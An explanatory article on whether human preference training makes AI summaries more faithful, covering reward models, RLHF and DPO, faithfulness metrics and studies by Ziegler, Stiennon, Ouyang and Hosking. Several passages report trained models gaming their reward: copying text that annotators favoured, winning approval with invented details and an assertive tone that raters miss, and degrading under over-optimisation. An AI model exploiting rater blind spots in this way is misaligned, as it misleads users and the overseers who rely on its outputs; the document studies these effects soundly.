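# Do human preferences reward factually consistent summaries, and does training on them make summaries more faithful?

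## Factual consistency, preference judgements and how models are trained on them

Automatic summarisation produces a short text that conveys the main content of a longer one. Language models write fluent summaries but sometimes add claims that have no basis in the original text. To improve the summaries, developers commonly train the models on human judgements. People compare two summaries of the same text and pick the better one, and training makes the model more likely to write the kind of summary they pick. The effect on accuracy depends on how much accuracy influenced their choices.

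Suppose a news item reads, "The town council voted on Tuesday to close the Mill Lane swimming pool in March because repairs would cost £2 million. Residents have handed in a petition with 4,000 signatures against the closure." Here are two summaries.

- Summary A: "Council closing Mill Lane pool in March. Repairs would cost £2 million. Petition has 4,000 signatures."
- Summary B: "Despite a petition with 4,000 signatures, the town council will close the Mill Lane pool in March rather than spend £2 million on repairs, and a new leisure centre will take its place."

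Summary B reads better, but it mentions a leisure centre that does not appear in the article. An annotator (a person paid to judge outputs) who checked every clause against the article would notice this and probably choose A. An annotator in a hurry might miss it. Another might notice the error and still choose B, because they think one wrong clause is acceptable in a summary that explains how the facts are related.

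A summary is *factually consistent* with its source, or *faithful* to it, when the source supports every claim in the summary. A meets this standard and B does not. Facts outside the article don't count. If the council had approved a leisure centre at some other meeting, B would be true but still unfaithful. If the reporter got the price wrong and the repairs would cost £3 million, A would be false but still faithful. Truth about the world is called *factuality*, though researchers often use that word for both properties. For example, *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) refers to factuality with respect to a given context and factuality with respect to general world knowledge; only the first is factual consistency.

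A claim that the source does not support is a *hallucination*. An *extrinsic* hallucination cannot be found in the source, like the leisure centre. An *intrinsic* one contradicts the source, as B would if it had the pool closing in May. *FEQA* (Durmus, He and Diab, 2020) gives a real intrinsic example. An article reported the death of the world's oldest person a few weeks after her 117th birthday and gave her date of birth as March 5, 1898. The model's summary gave that date, taken from the source, as the day she died. The two kinds can be hard to tell apart. In another *FEQA* example, an article described a basketball player's condition as unknown, and the summary reported that he had died in a helicopter crash. The paper classes this as information absent from the source, though one could as easily call it a contradiction.

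Three datasets recur in this research. TL;DR pairs Reddit posts with the short summaries that the posters added. XSum pairs about 204,000 BBC articles with one-sentence summaries that were originally the articles' opening lines. CNN/DailyMail pairs about 288,000 news articles with their bullet-point highlights. The dataset affects faithfulness a good deal, because models trained on CNN/DailyMail mostly copy and trim sentences from the article, while models trained on XSum rephrase. Durmus and colleagues asked annotators to judge 200 sentences from each of several models, leaving out exact copies. For one model, BERTSUM, an average of 95% of annotators called a sentence faithful on CNN/DailyMail, compared with 61% on XSum. Copying is an easy way to be faithful, so a model can become more faithful simply by copying more.

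### From a choice between two summaries to a reward model

Before preference training, a summarisation model usually goes through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which it learns to reproduce reference summaries written by people. SFT trains the model to make the reference text as probable as possible, an objective that does not distinguish important errors, such as a hallucinated fact, from trivial ones, such as the wrong choice of synonym. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020), the OpenAI study that made preference training standard for summaries, gives this as one reason to use human judgement.

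Their procedure is typical. For each Reddit post, they gathered summaries from the current model, the SFT model it started from, the original poster and various baselines. They sent pairs of these summaries to annotators, who picked the better one in each pair. Each resulting *preference judgement* consists of a post, two summaries and the annotator's choice between them. In other projects, annotators score the overall quality of each summary, and researchers derive the preference from the scores.

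Annotators disagree with one another, so a method that learns from their choices has to treat the choices as partly random. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and also serves to rank players from the results of their matches, does so by giving every summary a score r and setting

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability. Two summaries with equal scores are each predicted to win half the time. A summary that scores one point higher than another is predicted to win about 73% of comparisons, and one that scores two points higher about 88%. The predictions depend only on the difference between scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change them. Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scores so that the reference summaries averaged 0.

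The scores come from a *reward model*. Stiennon and colleagues built theirs by taking the SFT model and adding a layer that outputs a single number for a given source and summary. Training then adjusts the model so that the annotators' actual choices become as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry formula. This is the same as minimising, on average over all the pairs,

loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)),

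where x is the source, y⁺ the summary that the annotator chose and y⁻ the one that lost. When the reward model already has the chosen summary two points ahead, the loss is about 0.13. When it has the chosen summary two points behind, the loss is about 2.13, and the correction is much larger. In the swimming-pool example, if the annotator picked B, the correction raises B's score and lowers A's. Nothing in it singles out the leisure centre.

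### RLHF and DPO

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the reward model in place of the annotator. The summarisation model writes a summary, the reward model gives the complete summary a single score, and a learning algorithm (PPO, in the work of Stiennon and colleagues) changes the summarisation model so that high-scoring summaries become more likely. An unsupported clause in an otherwise excellent summary therefore gets no separate penalty, and it lowers the overall score only if the reward model has learned to take it into account.

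Maximising the score alone would be risky. The reward model has seen only the kinds of summary that annotators compared, and its scores for very different text may mean little. RLHF therefore includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Writing π for the model in training and π₀ for the SFT model, the objective is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the two models' probabilities have moved apart. For a single summary the reward works out as

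R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)].

If training has made a summary ten times more likely than it was under the SFT model, the penalty is β times log 10, or about 2.3β. Stiennon and colleagues include this penalty because it discourages the model from collapsing onto a single type of output and keeps the summaries close to those the reward model was trained on.

The strength of the penalty, β, controls how far a preference among annotators turns into a habit of the model. The summarisation model that maximises the objective has a known form:

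π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the SFT model wrote only summaries A and B, equally often, and suppose B scores one point higher, so that annotators choose it 73% of the time. With β = 1 the optimal model writes B 73% of the time as well. With β = 0.1 it writes B more than 99.99% of the time. A moderate majority among annotators has become near-uniform behaviour, and if B's advantage was its smoothness, the leisure centre comes along with it.

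Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues published in 2023, pursues the same objective without training a separate reward model. It starts from the formula for π* and solves it for the reward:

r(x, y) = β · log[π*(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + β · log Z(x).

Any reward can thus be written in terms of the model that would be optimal for it. The term with Z(x) depends only on the source. Both summaries in a pair have the same source, so when this expression goes into the Bradley–Terry formula, which uses only the difference between two rewards, the term cancels. What remains is a loss that one can compute from the summarisation model itself:

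loss = −log σ(β · log[π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − β · log[π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)]).

DPO training makes the chosen summary more likely relative to the rejected one, compared with the SFT model that training starts from. DPO is simpler to run than RLHF, and *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson, 2026) uses it for that reason. The two methods are equivalent at the ideal optimum, but real training runs may not reach it. RLHF with PPO also keeps generating and scoring new summaries during training, whereas basic DPO uses a fixed set of pairs.

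Both methods learn from a single overall verdict per pair, which does not record the reasons behind it. The annotator who preferred B may have liked its fluency, its length or the way it connected the petition to the vote. She may also have believed that the leisure centre was in the article. Even a careful instruction can combine several qualities in one judgement. Stiennon and colleagues judged a summary by how faithfully it conveyed the post to someone who could read only the summary. A summary can fail this test by leaving something out or by making something up.

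Human preferences between summaries can partly reflect length. Stiennon and colleagues found that their preference-trained models learned to write longer summaries than the SFT models did, and that differences in length accounted for about a third of the gap between the two in human preference at the larger model size. To find out what else had improved, they separately asked annotators to rate summaries on a seven-point scale for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. They defined accuracy as the degree to which the post contains the statements in the summary, which is equivalent to factual consistency.

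A large set of pairs can in principle show how much weight annotators gave to consistency, even though no single pair can, but only if consistency varies separately from the other qualities. If the smoother summary in most pairs also contains the invented detail, a reward model has little basis for distinguishing a preference for smooth prose from indifference to invented details. The reward model must also be able to detect unsupported claims, which is itself a hard problem.

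### Measuring factual consistency

The most direct way to measure factual consistency is to have people check a summary's claims against the source. Durmus and colleagues asked annotators whether each sentence was meaningful, then whether the source supported it, and if not, whether the information was missing from the source or in conflict with it. They added the first step after annotators in a pilot could not agree whether a garbled sentence about Chelsea beating Chelsea 5–3 was faithful. Even with this step, only about 70% of annotators sided with the majority on a typical XSum sentence, and this measure cannot fall below 50% on a yes-or-no question. On CNN/DailyMail, agreement ranged from 76% to 95%. Human checking is therefore least reliable on heavily rephrased summaries like XSum's, which also have the most errors.

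Automatic metrics are cheaper than human evaluation. ROUGE, the traditional metric, counts the words that a summary shares with a reference summary. It is a poor guide to faithfulness because a single wrong date barely changes the count. Entailment metrics measure faithfulness more directly, using a classifier to estimate whether the source implies the summary. FactCC was trained largely on sentences that its developers had corrupted artificially, for instance by swapping names or numbers, so it may miss other kinds of errors. AlignScore splits the source into chunks, scores each summary sentence against the chunk that fits it best, and averages the results. A sentence that correctly combines facts from distant parts of a long article may then score too low, and one bad sentence among many good ones may hardly change the average. Other metrics, including one proposed by Durmus and colleagues,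 turn the summary into questions and check whether a question-answering model finds the same answers in the source. Ye and colleagues warn that even the best metrics are unreliable on subtle inconsistencies and sometimes give accurate summaries low scores. They also found that scores depend heavily on how a model picks its words. On XSum, BART's average AlignScore was 61.9 when it searched for its most probable summary and 19.2 when it sampled words at random. A comparison between two training methods therefore means little unless both models pick their words in the same way.

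The third option is a language-model judge, a general-purpose model that reads the source and the summary and decides whether they are consistent. Judges can follow paraphrase better than older classifiers, but they may accept a plausible claim that isn't in the source. The software company Vectara has studied this problem in models that answer from retrieved documents, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Its paper *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) reports that both purpose-built detectors and language-model judges still have trouble identifying hallucinations. Vectara's FaithJudge aims to improve detection by giving the judge human-annotated examples.

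### How often current models add unsupported claims

Recent models still regularly write summaries that their sources don't fully support. In late 2025 Vectara relaunched its public hallucination leaderboard with more than 7,700 articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Vectara instructs each model to use only the passage, and its detection model, HHEM, flags the summaries it classifies as unsupported. The lowest rate was 3.3%, for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 all exceeded 10%, and Gemini 3 Pro, then newly released, had a rate of 13.6%. Vectara sells both HHEM and a tool for correcting hallucinations, so it has a commercial interest in the problem looking serious. The lowest rates are also sensitive to detector errors. If HHEM wrongly flagged 2% of faithful summaries, those errors would account for more than half of a 3.3% rate.

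Models look less faithful on Google's FACTS Grounding benchmark, which tests whether long answers stick to a document supplied with the request. This is a wider task than summarisation, and automated judges mark the answers. Cheng and colleagues reported in December 2025 that the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 74.2%, while GPT-5 scored 69.6%, Gemini 3 Pro 69.0% and Claude Opus 4.5 62.1%. Google's researchers designed the test and Google's models hold several of the top places, although Google DeepMind (2025) assigned the testing and the private half of the questions to Kaggle, a data-science platform that Google also owns. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had taken the lead by March 2026 with 76.17%, according to The Aggregate Digest, a newsletter. On both leaderboards Gemini 3 Pro did worse than an older and smaller Gemini model, so more capable models have not reliably been more faithful.

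These percentages depend on the benchmark as well as the model. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) gives GPT-4.1 a hallucination rate of 11.94%, but the same model fell short on more than half of its answers on FACTS Grounding. That difference is far larger than the gap between the best and worst models on the poster (6.26% and 20.74%).

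## The case that human preferences reward accurate summaries

Researchers can tell annotators to penalise claims that the source does not support. If the annotators read the source and follow the instruction, their choices should favour faithful summaries, and a model trained on those choices should invent less. Much of the evidence for this view comes from three OpenAI studies, two on summaries and one on a general assistant. In each, preference training reduced unsupported claims compared with at least one baseline, though how impressive the reduction is depends heavily on the baseline.

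### Accuracy through copying

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. Annotators working for Scale AI, a data-labelling company, read a text with four candidate summaries and picked the best. Under their instructions, a summary was good if it was useful, stated the important points accurately and made sense on its own, and bad if it included information that was not in the text. For news articles, a quotation that did not appear word for word in the article also counted against a summary. Annotators were not instructed to penalise copying.

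After 60,000 human labels, the model trained only on these choices, without reference summaries, copied whole sentences 71% of the time on TL;DR and 98% on CNN/DailyMail. On TL;DR, it rarely copied preambles such as "hi" or "okay". Its summaries began with the post's first three words 28% of the time overall, but only 0.2% of the time when the post opened with a preamble.

The researchers checked accuracy, in the sense of factual consistency, themselves on 30 texts from each dataset.

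| Training | Accurate on TL;DR | Accurate on CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then preferences | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| Preferences only | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |

The preference-only model was far more accurate than the others. Its accuracy works out at 87% on TL;DR and 97% on CNN/DailyMail, which the paper's text rounds to 90% and 95%. Annotators also preferred its summaries to those of the model with both kinds of training on 80% of TL;DR posts and 74% of news articles. Nobody had asked the model to copy sentences from the source, but it may have learned to do so because annotators penalised invention and a copied sentence is rarely false.

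This is still weak support for the optimistic view. A program that always copies the first three sentences would be just as faithful without having learned anything, and annotators preferred that program to the trained model by 55% to 45% on TL;DR and 60% to 40% on CNN/DailyMail. Ziegler and colleagues also suspected that some annotators were mainly checking for copying, which is much quicker than checking for accuracy. Annotators chose the copying model over the human-written reference summaries 96% of the time on TL;DR and 84% on CNN/DailyMail. This worried the researchers, who concluded that annotators were rewarding something other than the quality the researchers intended.

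The model trained with both supervised fine-tuning and human preferences is a better test because it mostly paraphrased, copying whole sentences only 6% of the time on TL;DR and 30% on CNN/DailyMail. Adding preference training raised accuracy by three summaries in 30 on TL;DR and by one on CNN/DailyMail, differences that chance could easily produce in samples this small. The paraphrasing models often swapped names or merged sentences in ways that made the summaries false, and training on 60,000 human labels did little to reduce these errors.

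### More careful annotation

Ziegler and colleagues thought their data quality was the limiting factor. According to OpenAI's summary of the follow-up project, annotators had often given high ratings to summaries the researchers considered average. For the 2020 study, Stiennon and colleagues therefore changed how they worked with annotators. They hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour, so nobody earned more by rushing. During training, the researchers showed annotators their own choices for some practice pairs and explained them. Annotators also wrote down their interpretation of each summary before reading the post, which exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss after reading it. The annotators agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with one another.

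The instructions for choosing between summaries listed six qualities in rough order of importance. Accuracy came third, after capturing the essence of the post and being clear, and ahead of purpose, concision and style. Annotators were therefore looking for errors as well as judging other qualities.

The team collected 64,832 comparisons on TL;DR and trained models with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. Annotators preferred the smaller model's summaries to the Reddit posters' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. They preferred the larger preference-trained model's summaries about 70% of the time, or 65% after a correction for length.

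A win rate like this could come entirely from better coverage or smoother prose, so the separate seven-point ratings matter more here. A summary could score 7 for accuracy only if it had no incorrect statements or misleading implications. Even a minor statement that was not in the post limited the score to 5, and a substantial one lowered it to 4. The preference-trained models beat the supervised ones on accuracy, as well as on coverage, coherence and overall quality. Coverage improved the most and was the rating that rose and fell with the overall score from model to model. The larger model earned a perfect overall score 45% of the time, compared with 20% for the supervised model of the same size and 23% for the reference summaries. OpenAI acknowledged that annotators still found some of its summaries inaccurate.

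Copying does not explain the improvement this time. Stiennon and colleagues estimated copying as the length of the longest sequence of word pairs that a summary shares, in order, with its source, divided by the number of word pairs in the summary. The larger models copied less after preference training than after supervised training alone, both on TL;DR (46.0% against 48.9%) and on news articles (51.2% against 56.9%). Only the smaller models copied more after preference training (53.3% against 49.0% on TL;DR). The summaries also got longer, which usually means more claims that could be wrong, so the models did not become more accurate by writing less.

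Some individual ratings show annotators catching subtle errors. One news article described how cabin crew had a family removed from a Transavia Airlines flight after accusing a crying toddler of causing a security breach. The smaller preference-trained model wrote that the incident "was later determined to have been justified", while the larger one attributed that claim to the airline. The smaller model's summary received 4 for accuracy and 3 overall, and the larger model's received 7 and 6. The larger model's summary also covered more of the story, but the accuracy score shows that the annotator noticed the missing attribution.

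The most direct evidence that these annotators penalised unsupported information came from a result that surprised the researchers. On CNN/DailyMail, annotators scored the first three sentences of an article higher than the human-written reference summary. To find out whether this was a mistake, the researchers went through 143 cases. In 20 of them, the opening sentences outscored the reference by at least three points. Ten of those 20 references contained information that was not in the article, and 13 left out a key point. The references come from the highlights on the news sites, so the extra information may well have been true. Annotators still marked it down because they could not find it in the article, as people judging faithfulness rather than factuality should. The omissions also lowered the scores, and the paper does not separate the two effects.

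### What the reward model picked up

Stiennon and colleagues also tested whether the reward model had learned to penalise errors. They used pairs of summaries in which they knew, or had good reason to think, that one was better.

In the first test, annotators made small edits to improve existing summaries. Other annotators preferred the edited version 84.1% of the time, without knowing which one it was. The 1.3-billion-parameter reward model scored the edited version higher 79.4% of the time and the 6.7-billion-parameter model 82.8%, so the larger model nearly matched people. Not every edit corrected a factual error, but some of the published examples did. In one, an editor changed "loved" to "liked" in a summary about a girl's feelings for the poster, and the reward rose by 0.82. In another, an editor changed a statement that the poster did not like a girl to say that he still did, and the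 reward rose by 0.64. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a lead of 0.64 gives the corrected summary a predicted 65% of the votes, so another moderately attractive feature of the uncorrected summary could have outweighed the correction. The model also made mistakes. One summary said the poster had lost a good friend when he had lost his phone, and the reward fell by 0.64 when an editor corrected it. The researchers drew these examples at random from small edits that had moved the reward by more than half a point, so a typical small edit may have had less effect.

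Another test reversed the roles of the people in a summary, so that a boss might apologise to an employee instead of the other way round. Almost all the words stay the same, so the error would barely change a ROUGE score. The smaller reward model scored the original higher in 92.9% of pairs and the larger one in 97.2%, which are high rates for an intrinsic hallucination. But some reversed summaries probably sound odd even to someone who has not read the post, so the test may overstate how well the reward models compare a summary with its source.

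The results are less encouraging for extrinsic hallucinations. Correcting an invented detail, such as the leisure centre in the swimming-pool summary, usually means deleting it, which shortens the summary. When an improvement shortened the summary, people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. The appendix gives slightly different figures for the same comparison (76.2% and 66.0%). It also reports that the model did as well as people when the improvement made the summary longer (89.2% for the model, 88.6% for people).

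One test came close to measuring whether reward models penalize invented content. The researchers took summaries of posts from r/tifu, a forum where people tell embarrassing stories about themselves rather than ask for advice, and added "What should I do?" to the end. The smaller reward model scored the original summary higher only 34.3% of the time, so it usually favoured the version with the made-up request. About two-thirds of the training posts were about relationships, where people often do ask for advice, and the model had presumably learned to associate the phrase with good summaries. The larger reward model got 74.5% of these pairs right, which is some evidence that larger models are harder to fool, although it still preferred the altered summary about a quarter of the time. Such weaknesses matter more as a summarizer is optimized more heavily for the reward, and Stiennon and colleagues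 found that too much optimization eventually made summaries worse.

### A general assistant

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the same method to a much wider range of tasks. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations that annotators had written, then used RLHF to produce InstructGPT. Annotators also marked whether outputs made up information on *closed-domain* tasks, such as summarisation or answering questions about a supplied text, where the answer should contain only information from the input. InstructGPT made up information in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

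This halving of hallucinations can't be credited to human preferences alone, because InstructGPT had been through both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, while GPT-3 had only learned to continue text from the internet. The effect of the preferences is clearer when InstructGPT is compared with the model that had only the supervised step. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, the announcement of these models, included that comparison. In a third-party copy of the page, the hallucination rates are 41.4% for GPT-3, 7.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 17.2% for InstructGPT. The paper gives a slightly different figure for InstructGPT, 21%, but the supervised model did much better than either figure. Supervised fine-tuning cut the rate in the announcement by about four-fifths, and the rate then more than doubled with RLHF.

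By contrast, answers to questions about the world improved. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, the announcement gives scores of 0.224 for GPT-3, 0.206 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.413 for InstructGPT (higher is better). The preference training that improved factuality thus coincided with a loss of faithfulness, so a claim that such training makes models "more truthful" can be right about factuality but wrong about faithfulness.

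Defenders of the optimistic view can reasonably reply that this result shows what happens when annotators' instructions rank something above accuracy. Ouyang and colleagues told annotators to put helpfulness first when they produced the training data, and to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation. The annotators may simply have followed those instructions. If a summary with an extra detail seemed more helpful, the training data would favour it, and the evaluation would then count the detail as a hallucination. The experiment might have come out differently if truthfulness had come first throughout. The closed-domain figures also cover more than summaries, which made up only 4.2% of the prompts in the reward model's dataset.

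The quality of the supervised data may matter just as much. In the 2020 study, the supervised models learned from summaries that Reddit users wrote of their own posts. Those users knew more about their lives than they had put in the posts, so a model that imitates them learns to add details that aren't there. In one randomly chosen example, a young man was unsure whether the girl he was seeing thought of them as a couple, but his own summary said their feelings were "obviously mutual". An annotator gave his summary 4 for accuracy and 6 overall, while the summaries from both preference-trained models got 7 for accuracy. InstructGPT's supervised data came from annotators whom OpenAI had hired and briefed. This difference could explain why preference training improved accuracy compared with imitating Reddit users but reduced it compared with imitating annotators who wrote careful answers. The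 explanation is tentative because there are only two studies, and they differ in many other ways. Stiennon and colleagues could have tested it by spending a similar amount on high-quality demonstrations to train a supervised model, but they judged this too expensive.

### Annotators on both sides of the test

A more general objection to the accuracy ratings in the later two studies is that they came from the same kind of annotator whose choices had trained the models, and in many cases probably from the same people. If annotators tend to miss an error, training won't penalise it, and they will miss it again when they rate the results. Ziegler and colleagues had already warned that using one group for both jobs is "perilous". Doing so can show that the model has learned to satisfy these annotators, but not that their judgements capture what the researchers care about.

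To see how misleading the ratings could be, suppose 40 out of 100 summaries contain an unsupported claim and annotators notice it in 25 of them. After preference training, the number of summaries with noticeable errors falls from 25 to 10, but the number with unnoticed errors rises from 15 to 30, perhaps because a plausible invention makes a summary seem more complete. Annotators would then report 10 bad summaries instead of 25, even though there would still be 40. The published ratings don't rule this out, but nothing suggests that it happened on such a scale either.

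The difference between rating accuracy and picking the better of two summaries weakens the objection. Someone comparing summaries can choose the more informative one without checking every clause, whereas someone scoring accuracy has to look for unsupported statements. Accuracy ratings should therefore reflect errors that people overlook through inattention when comparing, although they will not reflect errors that people cannot recognise at all.

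The role-reversal test doesn't depend on annotators to find errors, because the researchers made the errors themselves. But it tests the reward model rather than the summaries that the trained model writes. Ziegler and colleagues also judged accuracy themselves rather than rely on annotators, but the only large gain they found came from copying.

Using new annotators helps less than one might expect. Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group who had produced none of the training data, and this group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first. They also divided the original annotators into five groups and trained reward models on four of them. These models predicted the fifth group's choices 69.6% of the time, slightly below the 72.4% for the groups they were trained on, so they had learned more than the quirks of a few individuals. But the newly hired annotators came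 from the same vendors as the original ones and had not taken the screening test. If most people overlook a certain kind of error, new annotators will overlook it too.

How much the objection matters depends on how hard the errors are to find. Stiennon and colleagues thought that an inaccurate summary of a news article was easy to notice, since one only has to read the article. That was probably true of most of their data. The Reddit posts had at most 512 tokens and the summaries fewer than 48, so an annotator could compare them line by line in a few minutes. But some of the articles on Vectara's current leaderboard are about sixty times as long as the longest of those posts.

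## The case that overall preferences give factual errors too little weight

OpenAI trained its summarisation annotators to value accuracy. Other preference data comes from people without that training, who report how much they like an output. One worry is that these people mostly reward qualities they notice quickly, such as fluency and a confident tone, and give little weight to errors that take effort to find.

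In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested this idea in two experiments. Two of the three worked at Cohere, which sells language models, and the experiments included Cohere's models.

### What a factual error costs

The first experiment used 900 outputs from three tasks: summarising news articles, turning Amazon product specifications into sales descriptions, and answering how-to questions from wikiHow. Some outputs came from MPT 30B Instruct, Falcon 40B Instruct and two sizes of Cohere's Command model, and the rest were human-written reference texts.

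The judges were crowdworkers from Prolific, a platform for paid online studies, who saw two outputs at a time. One group marked whether each output contained any of ten types of error. A separate group gave each output an overall score from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good), using "whatever criteria you think are important".

The two most relevant of the ten types are *factuality* errors and *inconsistency*, which the paper equates with unfaithfulness. The others include refusing a reasonable request, ignoring formatting instructions, going off topic and repetition.

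The researchers then used a regression to see how well the error marks from one group predicted the scores from the other. The prediction has the form

score ≈ b − w₁e₁ − w₂e₂ − … − w₁₀e₁₀,

where each e is 1 if the output has that error and 0 if it doesn't, and b is the predicted score of an output with no errors. A weight w is the number of points that an output is expected to lose for having one error, if all its other errors stay the same. The researchers used a Lasso regression, which looks for weights that predict the scores well but adds a penalty for large weights. The penalty pulls every weight towards zero and sets the weakest ones to exactly zero.

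In the version published at the ICLR conference in 2024, Hosking and colleagues found that refusal had the largest weight, at 0.95 or more, compared with about 0.35 for factuality and 0.21 for inconsistency. An unfaithful output therefore lost about a fifth of a point on a five-point scale. Formatting errors (about 0.76) and irrelevance (about 0.60) also had larger weights than factual errors. Leaving out each error type in turn barely changed the remaining weights.

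Suppose an annotator gives Summary A of the swimming-pool article 3.5 and would give Summary B 3.9 without its invented leisure centre. Deducting 0.35 for this error still leaves B ahead at 3.55, so a preference derived from these scores would favour the summary with the error.

The effect on a model's average score is even smaller, because most outputs have no marked error. Crowdworkers marked an inconsistency in about 8% of Falcon's outputs. According to the regression, removing all of these inconsistencies would raise Falcon's average by less than 0.02 points. Falcon still had the highest average score, 3.79, just ahead of MPT at 3.76, although crowdworkers marked inconsistencies in only 3% of MPT's outputs.

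The zero weight for harmfulness is harder to interpret, because crowdworkers found almost no harmful outputs for the regression to use. The Lasso penalty shrinks the weights of rare errors the most, but this can't explain why refusal got the largest weight, because refusals were rarer (about 2% of outputs) than factuality errors and inconsistencies (about 6% each). If anything, the penalty made refusal look less important than it was.

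### First impressions

The regression is reliable only if the error marks are accurate. To check the marks, the researchers sometimes paired an output with a *distractor*, which the same model had written for a different prompt. For example, a summary of an article about a football match might appear under the article about the swimming pool. Annotators correctly marked distractors as irrelevant and inconsistent with the prompt. They also rated distractors lower than the other output in the pair more than 97% of the time, so most of them were paying attention.

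But annotators also marked more factuality errors in the distractors. This was a mistake, because a true statement about a football match is still true when paired with an article about a swimming pool, and the instructions told annotators to judge factuality regardless of the prompt. They also marked more distractors as contradicting themselves, though self-contradiction doesn't depend on the prompt either. Hosking and colleagues suspect that annotators quickly decided a response was bad and then found errors to match.

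A simpler possibility is that some annotators confused factuality with faithfulness and marked claims as false when they couldn't find them in the prompt. They could have misread "contradicts itself" in a similar way. Either explanation means that a factuality mark partly measures something else. If first impressions influenced the marks, the regression may even overstate how much a factual error lowers an output's score, because some outputs marked as false would really have lost points for other flaws.

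The annotators also spent little time on each pair of outputs. They earned £0.30 for scoring a pair and £0.60 for checking one for errors, and the median pay was over £13 an hour. At that rate, they took less than a minute and a half to read a prompt and score two responses. Annotators who checked for errors took less than three minutes per pair, although they were instructed to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.94 for refusal but only 0.64 for factuality.

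### Confident errors

Hosking and colleagues' second experiment looked at how tone affects these judgements. They added hidden instructions to the prompts, telling the models to be assertive or cautious, or to use complex or simple language, and included a control with no added instruction. They replaced the reference texts with outputs from Llama 2 13B Chat, a Meta model trained with RLHF, and collected 1,500 outputs in total. Separate groups of crowdworkers scored overall quality, marked errors and rated tone. The researchers also checked 300 outputs themselves to estimate the true error rates.

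The table gives the percentage of outputs marked as containing each kind of error, leaving out refusals.

| Hidden instruction | Inconsistency, crowdworkers | Inconsistency, researchers | Factuality, crowdworkers | Factuality, researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 15.2 | 4.3 | 20.3 |
| Cautious | 8.5 | 14.6 | 7.1 | 12.5 |
| Assertive | 2.6 | 19.3 | 2.2 | 24.6 |
| Simple language | 4.1 | 16.7 | 5.1 | 25.0 |
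| Complex language | 2.4 | 10.2 | 4.4 | 18.6 |

Crowdworkers reported far fewer errors than the researchers did in every condition. With no added instruction, they reported about one inconsistent output for every three the researchers found. The ratio was about one in seven for assertive outputs and more than half for cautious ones.

Crowdworkers also misjudged which style was more accurate. They reported more factual errors in cautious outputs than in assertive ones, while the researchers found about half as many in cautious outputs as in assertive ones. The paper suggests that cautious outputs had fewer errors because they tended to be shorter and so contained fewer claims that could be false.

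These comparisons between tones rest on few examples. The researchers' percentages correspond to about 60 outputs per condition. The difference between assertive outputs (24.6%, or 14 of 57) and cautious ones (12.5%, or 6 of 48) could be due to chance. The evidence that crowdworkers found fewer inconsistencies than the researchers is much stronger. Averaged over the five conditions, the researchers found inconsistencies in about 15% of outputs and the crowdworkers in fewer than 5%.

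The researchers' ratings may be biased, because they were testing their own hypothesis and could probably tell from the wording which outputs were meant to be assertive. They acknowledge that their ratings were not strictly unbiased. They may also have applied a stricter standard than the crowdworkers, who may have seen some of the same flaws but not considered them errors. Independent fact-checkers could have settled this, ideally by recording the passage that each false claim misrepresented.

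Among assertive outputs, the researchers found repetition in 10.5%, while crowdworkers found it in only 1.2%. Noticing repetition takes no outside knowledge, which suggests that the difficulty of checking facts is not the whole explanation. A confident tone may also make people read less critically in general.

The shortfall also affects the first experiment, because the regression treated many outputs with errors as error-free. That would make the penalty for an error look too small, but only slightly. If crowdworkers marked a third of the inconsistent outputs and none of the consistent ones, the missed outputs would lower the estimated penalty by only about a tenth. The errors they caught were probably the most obvious ones, so the penalty for the average error may be even smaller than the regression suggests.

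### Does preference training make models more assertive?

More assertive outputs also got higher overall quality scores (correlation 0.68), as did more complex ones (0.53). A reward model could therefore learn to reward assertiveness whether or not the claims are accurate.

It is unclear how much of the 0.68 reflects a bias. Crowdworkers rated assertiveness on a form that called it "persuasiveness" and asked how assertive and persuasive the response was. People might well find a good answer persuasive because it is good. The cautious instruction also made some responses less useful. It raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, and when a user asked how to make sloe gin, Command said it didn't know much about it and described how to make ordinary gin. An annotator who scored that response low may have been reacting to its content rather than its tone. Hosking and colleagues say they can't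 tell which way the causation runs.

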